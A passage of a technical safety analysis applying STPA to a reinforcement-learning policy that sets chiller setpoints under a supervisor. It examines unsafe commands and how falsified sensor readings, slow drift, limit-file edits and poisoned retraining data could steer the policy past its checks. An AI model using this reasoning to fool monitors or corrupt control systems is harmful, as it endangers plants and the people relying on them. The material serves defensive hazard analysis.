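Limits on setpoints and limits on measured conditions protect different things. In the example plant, which has the same 40 to 52 °F setpoint range, setting every chiller to 50 °F is within that range but breaks the 45 °F limit on supply water. A narrower range would prevent this without any sensor, but it would also rule out warmer water when it is safe and saves energy.

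*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a trial in occupied housing with a fixed rule against thermostat setpoints below 17 °C, whatever the controller produced. The paper says this rule ensured that the house never dropped to unsafe temperatures, which slightly overstates what a range limit can do. The rule stops the policy from setting the thermostat too low, but the house can still get cold with the setpoint at 17 °C or above if the heating breaks down or the thermostat reads high.

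In a measured limit, the bound itself can also depend on sensors. Luo and colleagues give this example from their trial:

$$t_1 \le \min\!\Big(h_3,\; 3+\max\big(h_1,\,\min(l_1,\; l_1+\tfrac{h_1-l_1}{h_2-l_2}(o_1-l_2))\big)\Big)$$

Here $t_1$ is a temperature reading, and the other symbols are either readings or values that the facility manager chose. As an invented example, let $o_1$ be the outdoor temperature, with $l_2=60$, $h_2=80$, $l_1=50$, $h_1=42$ and $h_3=52$, all in °F. When it is 80 °F outdoors, the inner part is 42, and adding 3 gives a limit of 45 °F. When it is 60 °F outdoors, the inner part is 50, and adding 3 gives 53, which the cap reduces to 52 °F. Someone who can make an 80 °F day read as 60 °F therefore raises the limit by 7 °F without tampering with the water sensor or any stored number.

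Limits on the size of a change fall in between. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for the chilled-water valves in a hotel's air-handling equipment. In each five-minute cycle, a fixed rule lets each valve move at most 10 percentage points from its last executed command. A valve therefore needs ten cycles, or 50 minutes, to go from closed to fully open. The rule needs no plant sensor, but it does need an accurate record of the last executed command. It also slows the policy's corrections as much as it slows harmful changes.

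### The controllers of the example plant

The table lists the example plant's controllers from most to least authority. The arrangement follows the trial's, except that the plant's own operator holds the switch for AI control.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback | Decision rule | Process model | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers at the plant, the policy's vendor and the building-management company | Edit limits; approve retrained networks | Logs, test scores, comparisons with the rule-based controller | Judgement, plus tests for new networks | Which conditions are safe and how the plant responds | Days to months; daily for retraining |
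| Operator | Turn AI control on or off; reject setpoints | Screen, alarms, mode display | Procedures and experience | Whether the water is cold enough, and who is in control | Minutes to hours |
| Supervisor | Accept, change or reject setpoints; hand back | Proposed setpoints, supply temperature, flow, mode | Fixed comparisons with stored limits | Present temperature and flow, last accepted setpoint, mode | Every proposal, and continuously in between |
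| Learned policy | 12 settings | 50 readings | Sample, predict, filter, choose | Present readings, plus the networks' picture of how the plant responds | Five minutes |
| Rule-based controller | The same kinds of settings | Plant readings | Fixed sequence of rules | Load, weather and equipment status | Minutes, while in control |

The policy and the rule-based controller sit side by side because they take turns controlling the same equipment. The local loops sit below both. The controllers are nested because each outer one works with the results of the inner ones, usually more slowly, and can change what the inner ones are allowed to do.

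The supervisor sits above the policy in the diagram because vertical position reflects authority, even though every setpoint passes from the policy to the supervisor. The supervisor can reject the policy's setpoints, but the policy cannot reject a handback. The diagram should still show the setpoints as commands to the plant, on a path that runs through the supervisor. If the analyst drew them as information for the supervisor, the third step of STPA would miss the policy's unsafe setpoints. The handbook treats such mistakes as minor because the fourth step usually recovers the same scenarios, but finding them there takes longer.

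The diagram should also separate the checks inside the policy from those in the building management system. In the trial, the policy's program did the sampling and filtering, and the building management system then ran its checks. The system that Gamble and Gao describe had a similar division. An intruder who takes over the policy's program also takes over the checks inside it, so only the checks in the building management system belong to the supervisor.

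Ali and colleagues built their safety rules without any learnable part, so training cannot weaken them. But the rules are not independent of the policy, because both run inside the same service and an intruder there could change both. Only a separate program communicates with the building's control system, and it sends commands only to units that a register marks as live. That program and its register are the part of the design that most resembles a supervisor.

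The process model in the policy's row needs different treatment from the others. Khan and Madnick gave their chiller's controller a process model with eight variables. The chilled-water temperature can be below, at or above its setpoint, and the other seven variables have two states each, which makes $3\times2^7=384$ combinations, few enough for an analyst to work through. Even if each of the policy's 50 readings had only two states, there would be $2^{50}$ combinations, more than $10^{15}$. It is more practical to group the readings by what they tell the policy, such as water temperature, cooling load, weather and equipment status, and to consider what happens when each group is wrong.

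The policy's process model also has two parts that change at different rates. The readings change every five minutes, and the networks' representation of how the plant responds changes once a day.

### Who can switch the policy on and off

The rule-based controller ran each trial plant by default. The policy could send settings as soon as it was ready, but the plant ignored them until a building management system operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the policy broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount, or if it produced no settings because of a bug or conflicting limits. The DeepMind and Google team and Trane could each turn the policy off by hand if its choices made them uncomfortable. After that, only Trane could turn it back on.

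The example plant uses the same arrangement but also requires a manual restart after automatic handbacks. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) calls a supervisor latched if it keeps control until a stated condition holds. An unlatched supervisor can return control as soon as the state looks safe again. Without a latch, someone who could make a reading hover around its limit could repeatedly switch the plant between the two controllers. With a latch, however, a single provoked handback keeps the policy off until a person restarts it.

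In the design by Ali and colleagues, software can also switch the policy on. A unit's controller starts in shadow mode, where the system logs its advice but does not carry it out. It can move to active mode after at least five hours if its predicted rate of violations is below 40 percent, or if an operator promotes it. It drops back automatically when the measured rate reaches 60 percent. The policy has so far run only in shadow mode, on 104 units of one hotel since September 2026, so these thresholds have not yet been used to protect a building. Anyone who can alter the predicted rate has some influence over which controller is in charge, and the diagram should have an arrow for that influence.

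The switch also needs an arrow back to the operator and the supervisor, because both need its position. In one test, Ali and colleagues found 78 of 104 units reporting that they were active while the software was sending no commands for them. The test caught this software fault before it reached production. An intruder who could produce the same mismatch in the example plant might leave the operator waiting for the policy to correct a temperature that no controller was correcting.

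### Shared sensors, the limits file and the retraining loop

Four controllers in the example plant rely on one supply water temperature sensor in the common pipe. The policy uses its reading to make predictions, the supervisor compares it with 45 °F, the rule-based controller uses it after a handback, and the operator sees it on the screen. The handbook suggests leaving individual sensors out of the diagram until the fourth step, but for a security analysis it is better to add the shared ones now, each as one box with an arrow to every controller that relies on it. Separate arrows from the plant to the controllers would suggest four independent sources.

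Each chiller also has its own sensor, which its local loop uses to reach the setpoint. When only one chiller is running, its sensor should read nearly the same as the one in the common pipe, although in the trial the two sometimes disagreed by 2 °F because of poor calibration. The chiller's sensor belongs in the diagram as a possible second source for the supervisor, along with any of the 126 measurements the trial's policy didn't read that would reveal warm water.

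The age of a reading matters as well as its value. In the trial, the policy's program filled short gaps in the measurements with earlier values from a configurable look-back period. An attacker who can block readings but not change them could therefore make the policy act on an old value for a while. The label on that arrow should give the longest gap the program will fill.

The limits file in the example plant corresponds to the trial's facility configuration, which also defines the sensors that the policy reads. Editing it is a command in the STPA sense, and a single edit affects every later decision. The trial team and Trane relaxed several limits that had proved too tight, so a malicious edit could pass for routine maintenance.

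Retraining forms a loop in which the policy's settings produce the data that determine its later settings. Luo and colleagues tightened this loop by training only on data from periods when the policy was in control. They had about ten times as much data from the rule-based controller, but because it followed fixed rules, that data taught the networks little about the effects of different settings. If the policy runs on alternate days, a month yields about 15 days of policy data. One falsified day would then make up nearly 7 percent of that month's training data, compared with about 3 percent if every day were used.

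Before deploying a new model, the team tested it against a few dozen known relationships. One test took a moment when the chillers' setpoint was 42 °F, moved the setpoint half a degree up and down, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the expected change. The average error over all the tests was the main factor in deciding whether to deploy the model. The tests were designed to expose networks that ignore the settings, and they do this well. They are less suited to finding falsified data, because they measure changes. If every logged water temperature were 2 °F too low, the predicted changes could still be right, and the model could pass.

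The approval arrow therefore needs a label that states what the test examines and who can bypass it. Ali and colleagues retrain their policy on the device every night at two o'clock, score the candidate on data from Sundays kept out of training, and then replace a single file while the system is running. Copying the old file back quickly undoes the change, but anyone with permission to write that file can replace the policy without retraining.

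### Two common drawing errors

Analysts often draw the supervisor as a filter on the arrow between the policy and the plant, with no process model of its own. This is nearly right for a supervisor that enforces only range limits, since all it needs is the stored limits and the present mode. It is wrong for one that enforces measured limits, as the mathematics of such a filter makes clear. Hobbs and colleagues studied a neural network meant to fly an aircraft in formation. A safety filter between the network and the aircraft computes

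$$u_{\text{act}}(x)=\arg\min_{u}\;\lVert u_{\text{des}}-u\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad BC_i(x,u)\ge 0\ \text{ for every } i .$$

The network's command is $u_{\text{des}}$, and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command that the aircraft receives. Each condition $BC_i$ represents a safety requirement, such as keeping a minimum distance from the other aircraft. If the network's command meets all the conditions, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the closest command that meets them. Every condition depends on the state $x$, which the filter gets from sensors, so errors in the sensed state can make the filter misclassify commands as safe or unsafe.

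Hobbs and colleagues drew a filter, a monitor and a human safety pilot as separate supervisors. The filter prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside the permitted airspace. The monitor tracks quantities such as speed and angle of attack, and switches control to the pilot if one goes out of bounds. The pilot watches for softer signs of trouble and can take over at any time. The study is a precedent for drawing the supervisor as a controller, but it offers little on attacks. It assumes flights without adversaries, although its list of possible causes includes a malicious actor gaining control of the aircraft.

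The third step cannot find a supervisor's unsafe commands if the supervisor is drawn without a process model. Suppose the water in the example plant is at 46 °F, but someone changes only the supervisor's copy of the reading to 39 °F. The policy has the correct reading and proposes colder water. The supervisor rejects the proposal because it has a rule against cooling water that is already near 40 °F, to guard against freezing, and the water stays warm. An analysis that examined only the policy's commands would miss this case because the policy's command was correct.

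The other common error is to end the diagram at the operator, leaving out the people who edit the limits. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) recommends including non-technical controllers such as training, human oversight and government regulation. Whoever edits the limits affects the plant more directly than any of these. In the trial, the limits came out of discussions between DeepMind and Google, Trane, and the managers of each facility, so a complete diagram has at least three organisations at the top. It should show which of them can change the limits file and which can only request a change.

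Including the editors in the diagram also reveals a gap in their feedback. They soon find out when a limit is too tight, because the policy runs out of candidates or cannot do what the rule-based controller does routinely. The trial team discovered its overly tight limits in both ways. A limit that is too loose causes no such symptoms, and the plant may run for months before conditions arise that require the missing protection. If the operator's screen displayed the current limits and the date of the last change, drawn as an arrow from the limits file, someone outside the editing group could notice a loose limit.

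## Listing unsafe setpoints and unsafe interventions

In the third step of STPA, the analyst identifies the plant conditions in which each command in the control structure would lead to a hazard. The conditions matter because engineers would leave out of the design any command that was always unsafe. A setpoint of 44 °F or a handback can be safe one afternoon and unsafe the next.

### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

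A command can be unsafe because a controller gives it, withholds it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. The *STPA Handbook* describes this list as provably complete. A command that has a numerical value, as most setpoints do, can also be too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

Duration matters only for commands that last. A setpoint stays in force until another replaces it, so it can last too long. A handback is a single event, so if the policy then stays off too long, the analyst records a failure to switch it back on.

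Each entry gives the controller, the kind of error, the command, the plant condition and the hazard, as in "The policy stops a chiller while the other chillers cannot carry the load [H-1]." The condition has to be the true state of the plant, even if the controller's estimate differs. An entry such as "the policy raises the setpoint when its sensor reads low" mixes an unsafe command with one of its causes, and causes belong in the fourth step.

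The trial by Luo and colleagues shows why the true state matters. A chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the common pipe, so a chiller set to 47 °F delivered water that the common sensor read as 45 °F. The networks had learned this difference, so the policy could use a 47 °F setpoint without breaking the 45 °F limit. An entry listing every setpoint above 45 °F as unsafe would have prevented this. But once a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint produces water at 47 °F and is unsafe, so the entry has to specify the water temperature rather than the setpoint.

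### The table for the example plant

Two kinds of command did not fit hazards H-1 to H-4. Pumps that push too little water through the buildings can leave the server room warm even when the supply water is cold, and a chiller that starts too often can overheat its motor. The handbook treats an unsafe command without a hazard as a sign that the list of hazards may be incomplete, so the example plant needs two more:

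- H-5: The buildings receive less cooling than they need for longer than the most sensitive load tolerates (L-1, L-3)
- H-6: A chiller switches on and off more often than its motor tolerates (L-2)

| No. | Controller and command | Error | Plant condition that makes it unsafe | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-1 | Policy raises the chillers' setpoints | Given | The new setpoints would bring supply water above 45 °F | H-1 |
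| U-2 | Policy lowers the chillers' setpoints | Withheld | Supply water is at 45 °F and the load is rising | H-1 |
| U-3 | Policy lowers the pump pressure | Given | Supply water is at 44 °F and the buildings' water valves are already fully open | H-5 |
| U-4 | Policy stops a chiller | Given | The other chillers cannot carry the load for the next two hours | H-1, H-5 |
| U-5 | Policy starts a chiller | Given | That chiller switched on or off within the past two hours | H-6 |
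| U-6 | Supervisor hands back | Withheld | Supply water has been above 45 °F for five minutes | H-1 |
| U-7 | Supervisor hands back | Mistimed | The plant is halfway through a change from outside-air cooling to chillers | H-1, H-3 |
| U-8 | Supervisor changes one setting and passes the rest | Given | The other settings are safe only with the original value | H-2, H-5 |
| U-9 | Supervisor rejects a chiller start | Given | Supply water is above 45 °F and the running chillers cannot cool it | H-1, H-5 |
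| U-10 | Supervisor keeps the last accepted settings in force | Too long | The load has risen since it accepted them | H-1, H-5 |
| U-11 | Operator turns the policy off | Withheld | Supply water is above 45 °F and no automatic handback has happened | H-1 |
| U-12 | Operator turns the policy off | Given | The rule-based controller has stopped | H-1, H-3 |
| U-13 | Operator turns the policy on | Too early | The fault that caused the last handback is still present | H-1 |

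U-1 stays in the table even though the supervisor should catch it. STPA is a worst-case method, and the handbook keeps such entries because a safeguard may be absent or ineffective when it is needed. The owner also wants a policy that does not propose warm water.

No entry leads to H-4, the hazard of false records, because none of these three controllers issues a command that changes a record. The technicians who calibrate the sensors do issue such commands, so an owner who wants the analysis to cover L-4 fully should add them to the control structure and list their commands in the same way.

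### Settings that pass every check separately

At one of the trial's two sites, the policy could run zero to three chillers with their compressors on, and zero to three in free cooling, which uses cold outside air. Depending on the weather, zero is a sensible value for either setting, but if both are zero, nothing cools the water, even though each setting is within its range. A separate lower limit on the sum would prevent this, but the people writing the limits have to anticipate the problem.

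Warm water and low flow are harder to notice. The cooling that the buildings receive, in tons (one ton is about 3.5 kW), is

$$Q=\frac{F\,(T_r-T_s)}{24},$$

where $F$ is the water flow in gallons a minute, and $T_s$ and $T_r$ are the temperatures of the supply and return water in °F. Suppose the buildings need 500 tons on a hot afternoon, their water valves are fully open, and the water returns at 56 °F. Suppose also that the pumps move 1,000 gallons a minute at 20 pounds per square inch, the top of the range that the trial's policy could choose. At the bottom of that range, 12.5 pounds per square inch, the flow falls to about 790 gallons a minute, because flow through a fixed opening varies with the square root of pressure.

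| Supply water | Pump pressure | Cooling delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 44 °F | 20 psi | 500 tons |
| 40 °F | 12.5 psi | 527 tons |
| 44 °F | 12.5 psi | 395 tons |

Supply water at 44 °F is safe at the higher pressure, and the lower pressure is safe with colder water. Combining 44 °F water with the lower pressure leaves the buildings about a fifth short of cooling. The real shortage would be somewhat smaller, since slower water is warmer when it leaves the buildings, but it would not trigger the 45 °F limit or the range limits.

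Luo and colleagues simplified their policy's work by letting each measured limit apply to a single sensor. The bound itself may depend on other readings, however, so their format can express the missing rule as a lower limit on flow that rises with the supply temperature:

$$F \ge \frac{24\,Q_{\text{need}}}{T_r-T_s}.$$

At 44 °F and 500 tons, this requires 1,000 gallons a minute. The rule depends on several readings, including an estimate of the load, and a false value in any of them could loosen the limit.

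Errors can also build up over time. If the supervisor lets a chiller's setpoint move by at most 0.5 °F in each five-minute decision, the setpoint can still cross the whole permitted range, from 40 to 52 °F, in 24 decisions, or two hours. Every step and every value along the way is within the supervisor's limits. The limit on step size only slows the climb, so the plant depends entirely on the measured limit of 45 °F.

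The same limit then slows the recovery. Returning from 52 to 45 °F takes 14 decisions, or 70 minutes, but the server room tolerates water above 45 °F for only 15 minutes. Even if the water followed the setpoint instantly, the policy could raise the setpoint only two steps, to 46 °F, and still return in time. The supervisor should therefore apply the limit only to increases and let the policy lower the setpoint as fast as the chillers can follow.

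### A wrong stop and the two-hour rule

In the trial, hand-written rules chose the number of chillers, because a chiller could switch on and off only once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. An analyst who looked for unsafe commands only in the learned part of the policy would miss U-4, the policy command whose effects last longest.

In the example plant, the supervisor enforces the two-hour rule for both the policy and the rule-based controller. Suppose the water loop holds 20,000 gallons, and stopping a chiller leaves the plant 50 tons short. A ton of cooling removes 12,000 BTU an hour, a gallon of water weighs 8.34 pounds, and one BTU warms a pound of water by 1 °F. The water therefore warms by

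$$\frac{50\times 12{,}000}{8.34\times 20{,}000}\approx 3.6\ \text{°F per hour}.$$

Starting from 43 °F, the chilled water reaches only 43.9 °F after 15 minutes, so a 15-minute forecast shows no problem. The water passes 45 °F after 33 minutes. The server room's tolerance runs out after 48 minutes, and the rule still blocks a restart for another 72 minutes. Handing control back to the rule-based controller doesn't help, because it isn't allowed to start the chiller either.

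The handbook turns each unsafe command into a constraint by inverting it, and two of these constraints conflict. U-5 becomes a rule that no chiller may start within two hours of its last switch. U-9 becomes a rule that the supervisor must not reject a start when the water is too warm. After a wrong stop, the plant cannot obey both, so its designers have to choose in advance which rule takes priority. The start should be allowed, because one extra start adds some wear to the motor, while an hour of warm water can shut down the server room.

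An exception that lifts the two-hour rule whenever the water reads warm would let a false reading switch a chiller on and off repeatedly. A better exception allows one early restart after the water has read above 45 °F for five minutes, then keeps the chiller running for two hours. A false reading could then cause only one extra start in that time. The chiller's own freeze protection must still be able to shut the chiller down.

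The exception also has to act early. In August 2023, a lightning strike caused a voltage dip that shut down chillers at Microsoft's data centers in Sydney, according to Data Center Dynamics' *staffing levels are data centers at risk of unnecessary outages*. Thirteen chillers did not restart automatically, so staff went to the roofs to restart them one by one. When they reached the last five, the loop water was so warm that the chillers' self-protection blocked a restart. Staff had to shut down servers to cool the water enough for a restart, and the chillers came back about three and a half hours after the dip.

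The protective rule worked as designed, but it blocked the one action that would have cooled the water. The commands were also issued in the wrong order. Microsoft has since told its staff to restart the chillers with the highest load first, and says its original night team would have been large enough had they used this order.

### Unsafe commands from the supervisor

The requirements Hobbs and colleagues wrote for the safety filter in their aircraft study apply almost directly to a plant's supervisor. The filter must correct a command that would break a safety limit, but its corrections must stay within what the aircraft's structure and the pilot's body can take. It must act only when necessary, and the crew needs a plan for when it fails.

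A supervisor breaks the requirement on its own corrections when it clips a setpoint, which means moving it to the nearest permitted value. Suppose engineers have temporarily raised the lowest permitted water temperature to 44 °F. On the hot afternoon described above, the policy proposes 40 °F water at 12.5 pounds per square inch, which would deliver 527 tons. The supervisor changes 40 to 44 °F and leaves the pressure unchanged. The buildings receive 395 tons, from a combination that the policy never proposed and nobody has checked (U-8). A change in the opposite direction, to colder water at a low flow, could freeze water inside a chiller.

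The filter that Hobbs and colleagues studied avoids part of this problem by adjusting the whole command at once until it meets every condition. The filter still fails if no condition covers the combination of settings. A supervisor that checks settings one by one should reject the whole set when any of them breaks a limit.

Rejecting a proposal also carries risk, because the plant keeps running on the last accepted settings. If the supervisor rejects six proposals in a row on a warming morning, the plant spends half an hour on settings chosen for a smaller load. A counter that returns control to the rule-based controller after a few rejections would limit U-10, as long as that controller is ready.

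The timing of a handback to the rule-based controller matters most when the plant is changing modes. During a switch from outside-air cooling to chillers, neither may be able to carry the full load, and a controller that takes over then may reverse the switch or restart it. A handback can also make the setpoints jump if the limit on the size of each change applies to the policy but not to the rules. A supervisor could delay a handback until the mode change is complete, but only if the water is cold enough to allow the delay.

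Hobbs and colleagues also want designers to decide how often the filter may miss an unsafe command and how often it may correct a safe one. In the example plant, the five-minute wait before a handback is one such decision. It prevents handbacks over brief temperature spikes but uses up a third of the time that the server room tolerates.

### Testing a policy phase by phase

Analysts disagree on how much STPA has to change for a learned policy. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied the ordinary steps to three AI systems, one of which uses reinforcement learning to set insulin doses for people with diabetes. They found that the steps still work with some adaptations, for example to deal with the model's opacity. In RL-STPA (April 2026), Senczyszyn and colleagues change the method more. They treat the network as a single block, so they look for unsafe behaviour by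 experiment.

Coverage-guided perturbation testing tests a policy one phase at a time, although the policy is trained on the whole task. In each phase, the tests search a grid of disturbances and concentrate on the regions that seem most critical. The failures are used to set limits on where the policy may operate and to change its reward and training.

The reported simulations tested how well a delivery drone avoided trees, with 20 runs per condition. The drone got past a single tree every time in still air and in a breeze of 2.25 metres a second. Its success rate fell to 95 percent at 4.5 metres a second, 55 percent at 9 and 40 percent at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the rate was 90 percent. The main fault was steering by the wrong amount, which corresponds to a setpoint that is too high or too low.

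Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres a second, but their results are too weak to support this. One run in 20 failed at that wind speed, and even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate of nearly 14 percent. In still air, the drone also came closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 metres. They list this as a hazard but still counted those runs as successes.

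To correct the faults, they added training stages with increasing wind, each 3 million steps long, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They have not published the results of this retraining, so there is no published test of the step that feeds hazards back into training. They also state that the method cannot guarantee finding every loss scenario, that it shows correlations with failure rather than causes, and that a simulation may miss real-world dangers.

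For a cooling plant, each test would have to last several hours, because the two-hour rule can make a harmless-looking stop hazardous long after the command. A grid with five levels of each of three disturbances has 125 combinations. Twenty six-hour runs for each combination would take five days, so testing the whole grid on a live plant would take 625 days. The method therefore needs a simulator, and Luo and colleagues did not have one that was accurate enough.

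The disturbances would also need to differ from the drone's sensor faults, which were random noise, a partly blocked view and delay. Random noise largely averages out over several hours in a plant, but a steady 2 °F offset or a slow drift does not. An attacker would choose an error of this kind and time it for a hot afternoon. The longest delay in the drone tests was five time steps, or 25 minutes in the example plant, which is already longer than the server room tolerates.

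Success would also need a different measure, since a plant has no tree to get past. Good measures would be the minutes that supply water spends above 45 °F and the cooling shortage described in H-5. BCOOLER handles limits by discarding candidate actions and has no penalty in its reward to adjust, so feeding hazards back into the policy would mean adding a limit to its filter or a test before its daily update.

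Division into phases suits chemical batch processes better, since a recipe already consists of steps such as filling, heating, reacting and cooling. But overfilling may do no harm until the reaction starts. Testing each phase on its own, as Senczyszyn and colleagues did with the drone, would miss this delayed harm unless every test started from the bad states that earlier phases can leave.

### Reinforcement learning as the search tool

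*STPA-RL* (Chang, Kwon and Kwon, 2024) has a confusingly similar name, but it uses reinforcement learning as a tool for analyzing a system that contains no learned policy. A learning agent operates a model of the system, and the analyst records the paths by which the agent reaches a hazard as candidate loss scenarios for the fourth step of STPA.

Chang, Kwon and Kwon applied this to railway platform doors. Their model has four door positions, three train states, two commands (open and close), and a variable for whether an obstacle is present, which gives $4\times3\times2\times2=48$ combinations, half of them hazardous. The agent trained for 1,000 episodes with a reward for safe commands, and another 1,000 simulated episodes yielded 38 loss scenarios. Most of the possible hazardous combinations involved closing the doors on a person or object, but the most frequent hazard in the simulation,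 at 38 percent, was failing to close them before departure.

That percentage describes how one trained agent behaved in one model. It is a poor guide to how often a real door controller would fail, and even less useful for predicting what an attacker would do, because an attacker can seek out a rare condition. With only 48 combinations, an analyst could also check every one by hand.

The method would be more useful for the example plant, whose 50 readings have too many combinations to check them all. Given a good simulator, a search agent rewarded for reaching a hazard could look for sequences of individually acceptable settings that end in warm water or too little cooling. The agent would examine the policy from outside, while RL-STPA also changes how the policy is trained.

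## Tracing falsified inputs to unsafe setpoints

In the fourth step of STPA, an analyst can also find loss scenarios by hand, working backwards from each entry in the table of unsafe commands. False feedback can mislead any controller, but it needs particular attention with a learned policy, because the policy can issue unsafe setpoints even when its software is intact. The 2 °F calibration difference in the trial by Luo and colleagues shows how this can happen.

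### Two sensors that disagreed by 2 °F

The 45 °F limit applied to the main sensor in the common pipe, but the chillers' own sensors read 2 °F higher. The policy learned this offset and set the chillers to 47 °F when warmer water saved energy, so the main sensor showed the permitted 45 °F.

The episode came from sensor drift, not an attack, and Luo and colleagues list it among the policy's improvements on the rule-based controller. They treat the main sensor as correct and were in a position to know, but the readings alone cannot show which sensors were wrong. If the main sensor had read 2 °F low and the chillers' sensors had been accurate, the recorded temperatures would have been the same. The water would have been at 47 °F, 2 °F too warm, while the policy and the supervisor both received a reading of 45 °F.

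The same reasoning works for any offset. Let $d$ be the number of degrees by which the main sensor reads low. The policy keeps the reading, $T-d$, at or below 45 °F, so the true supply temperature $T$ can rise to

$$T_{\max}=\min(45+d,\;52).$$

The range limits allow setpoints up to 52 °F. The chillers' loops use their own sensors to hold the water at the setpoint, so the range limit stops the temperature rise at $d=7$, even though the supervisor has no accurate reading of the water. If the chillers' sensors also read low by $e$ degrees, the water can reach $52+e$ °F. The policy's safety margin reduces the rise slightly, since a standard deviation of 0.3 °F among the networks lowers the true temperature at $d=2$ from 47 to 46.7 °F.

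The table leaves out that margin and compares the policy with a rule-based controller that always sets the chillers to 45 °F. This rule is realistic because many of the rule-based controller's settings in the trial's logs never changed. All values are in °F.

| Main sensor reads low by | True water under the policy | Main reading under the policy | True water under the fixed rule | Main reading under the fixed rule |
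|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | 47 | 45 | 45 | 43 |
| 7 | 52 | 45 | 45 | 38 |
| 9 | 52 | 43 | 45 | 36 |

The fixed rule ignores the main sensor, so it keeps the water at 45 °F and the false reading stays at 38 °F. An operator who sees that reading from chillers set to 45 °F has a reason to check the sensor. The policy instead raises the setpoints until the main sensor reads 45 °F again. The only remaining sign of the false reading is the gap between the chillers' setpoints and the main reading, which an operator who watches only the water temperature will miss.

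A less robust rule, such as one that raised the chillers' setpoints by half a degree whenever the main sensor read below 45 °F, would lead to the same temperature as the policy. But an engineer can read the program to find out which sensors each rule uses. The networks can combine any of 50 readings, so the engineer has to run tests to find out how the policy responds to a false one.

Warmer supply water delivers less cooling to the buildings. With 1,000 gallons a minute and water returning at 56 °F, supply water delivers about 458 tons of cooling at 45 °F, 375 tons at 47 °F and 167 tons at 52 °F. The real shortfalls would be somewhat smaller because the return water would warm up too.

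### Where someone would have to change the reading

A scenario has to state what a person must be able to alter, and from where. For the 47 °F water to go unnoticed, the person must change the main reading before it reaches the separate controllers, either at the sensor or in the equipment that first records it. If the person changed only the copy that goes to the policy, the supervisor would still have the true 47 °F reading and would hand back control after five minutes, and the policy would stay off until someone restarted it.

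If the main sensor reads high, the policy lowers the setpoints and wastes energy making water colder than necessary. If it reads more than 5 °F high, even the lowest setpoint, 40 °F, leaves the reading above 45 °F, so no candidate passes the policy's filter and control returns to the rules. An attacker who can only raise the reading can therefore force control back to the rules but cannot warm the water while the rule-based controller works properly.

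Other readings can also lead to commands in the table of unsafe actions.

| Reading | Error | Resulting command | Would an accurate main temperature sensor expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling load | Too low | Policy stops a chiller (U-4) | Yes, but only once the water has warmed |
| Outdoor temperature | Too low | Policy raises setpoints under a limit that loosens in cool weather (U-1) | Yes, if the supervisor's own limit is fixed |
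| Equipment status | Stopped chiller shown as running | Policy stops another chiller (U-4) | Yes, but only once the water has warmed |
| Water flow | Too high | Policy lowers the pump pressure (U-3) | No, because the water stays cold |

In the first and third cases, the two-hour rule may by then prevent the plant from restarting the chiller. The flow reading needs its own cross-check, for instance against the return temperature, because slower water comes back warmer.

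### What the policy's own checks would notice

The ten networks' disagreement measures how unfamiliar a situation is, so Luo and colleagues expect it to be low for combinations of readings and settings that occur often in the training data. A false reading of 45 °F need not cause any disagreement, because the policy spends much of its time near that limit and such readings are familiar. For the safety margin to absorb an error of 2 °F, the networks' predictions would need a standard deviation of 2 °F.

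The networks might disagree more on the first day if the chillers' sensors are among the 50 inputs, because a sudden gap between those sensors and the main sensor is a new combination. The policy may then drop more candidates. But the next day's training data include the gap, and after some days it is no longer new.

The program also checked incoming data. While preparing the trial, the team found missing values, physically implausible values, sudden jumps, stuck sensors, and sensors whose units differed from those of the limits. A wrong unit alone can disable a limit. If a sensor reported in Celsius and the program compared its value with a limit of 45 °F, the water could reach 113 °F before the program detected a violation. Automatic checks caught many such problems during operation, but the team found others only by watching the policy closely or after control had passed from the policy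 to the rules.

A steady offset of 2 °F would pass every check on that list except the one for sudden jumps, which would flag only the first reading. Legitimate maintenance also causes jumps. One of the trial's plots shows a large one when someone recalibrated the chillers' sensors.

Comparing each reading with a forecast is a stricter test. The hotel system by Ali and colleagues forecasts each unit's next temperature and reports the error of its previous forecast to show how reliable the new one is likely to be. Over eighteen months of data, the average error for air-handling units was 0.37 °C. A sudden offset of 2 °F (1.1 °C) would be about three times that, so the first false reading would stand out. An offset that grew by a twentieth of a degree every five minutes would not stand out, because each forecast starts from recent readings that already contain most of the offset.

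### When false readings become training data

Daily retraining can turn a lasting falsification into learned behaviour. Suppose the main sensor begins to read 2 °F low. Networks that predict its reading mainly from the chillers' setpoints will still predict 45 °F for a 45 °F setpoint, so the policy may at first leave the setpoint alone, even though the sensor shows 43 °F. But every new record pairs a setpoint with a reading 2 °F lower than before. As these records accumulate, the prediction for a 45 °F setpoint falls towards 43 °F, and slightly warmer setpoints begin to pass the filter. When the policy tries one and the reading stays within the limit, the result is added to the training data and supports a further increase.

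Repairing the sensor does not undo this. The policy may still set the chillers to 47 °F because it predicts 45 °F, but the repaired sensor then reads 47 °F and the supervisor takes control from the policy after five minutes. The water is warm only briefly, and the lasting effect is on the policy's availability. Luo and colleagues trained only on data from periods when the policy was in control, so a policy that keeps losing control collects few of the accurate records that would correct it, and someone has to find and delete the false ones.

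Ali and colleagues treat a bad reading as a bad training example. Their forecaster takes one training step every five minutes, and five gates protect the network's weights from missing readings, out-of-range values, non-finite values, oversized training steps, and failures in saving or loading the model. Because step size is limited, one corrupt reading can change each weight by no more than a small fixed amount, however wrong the reading is. The next genuine reading then pushes the weights back. Ali and colleagues label this property of the design as proposed, meaning that they have not measured it.

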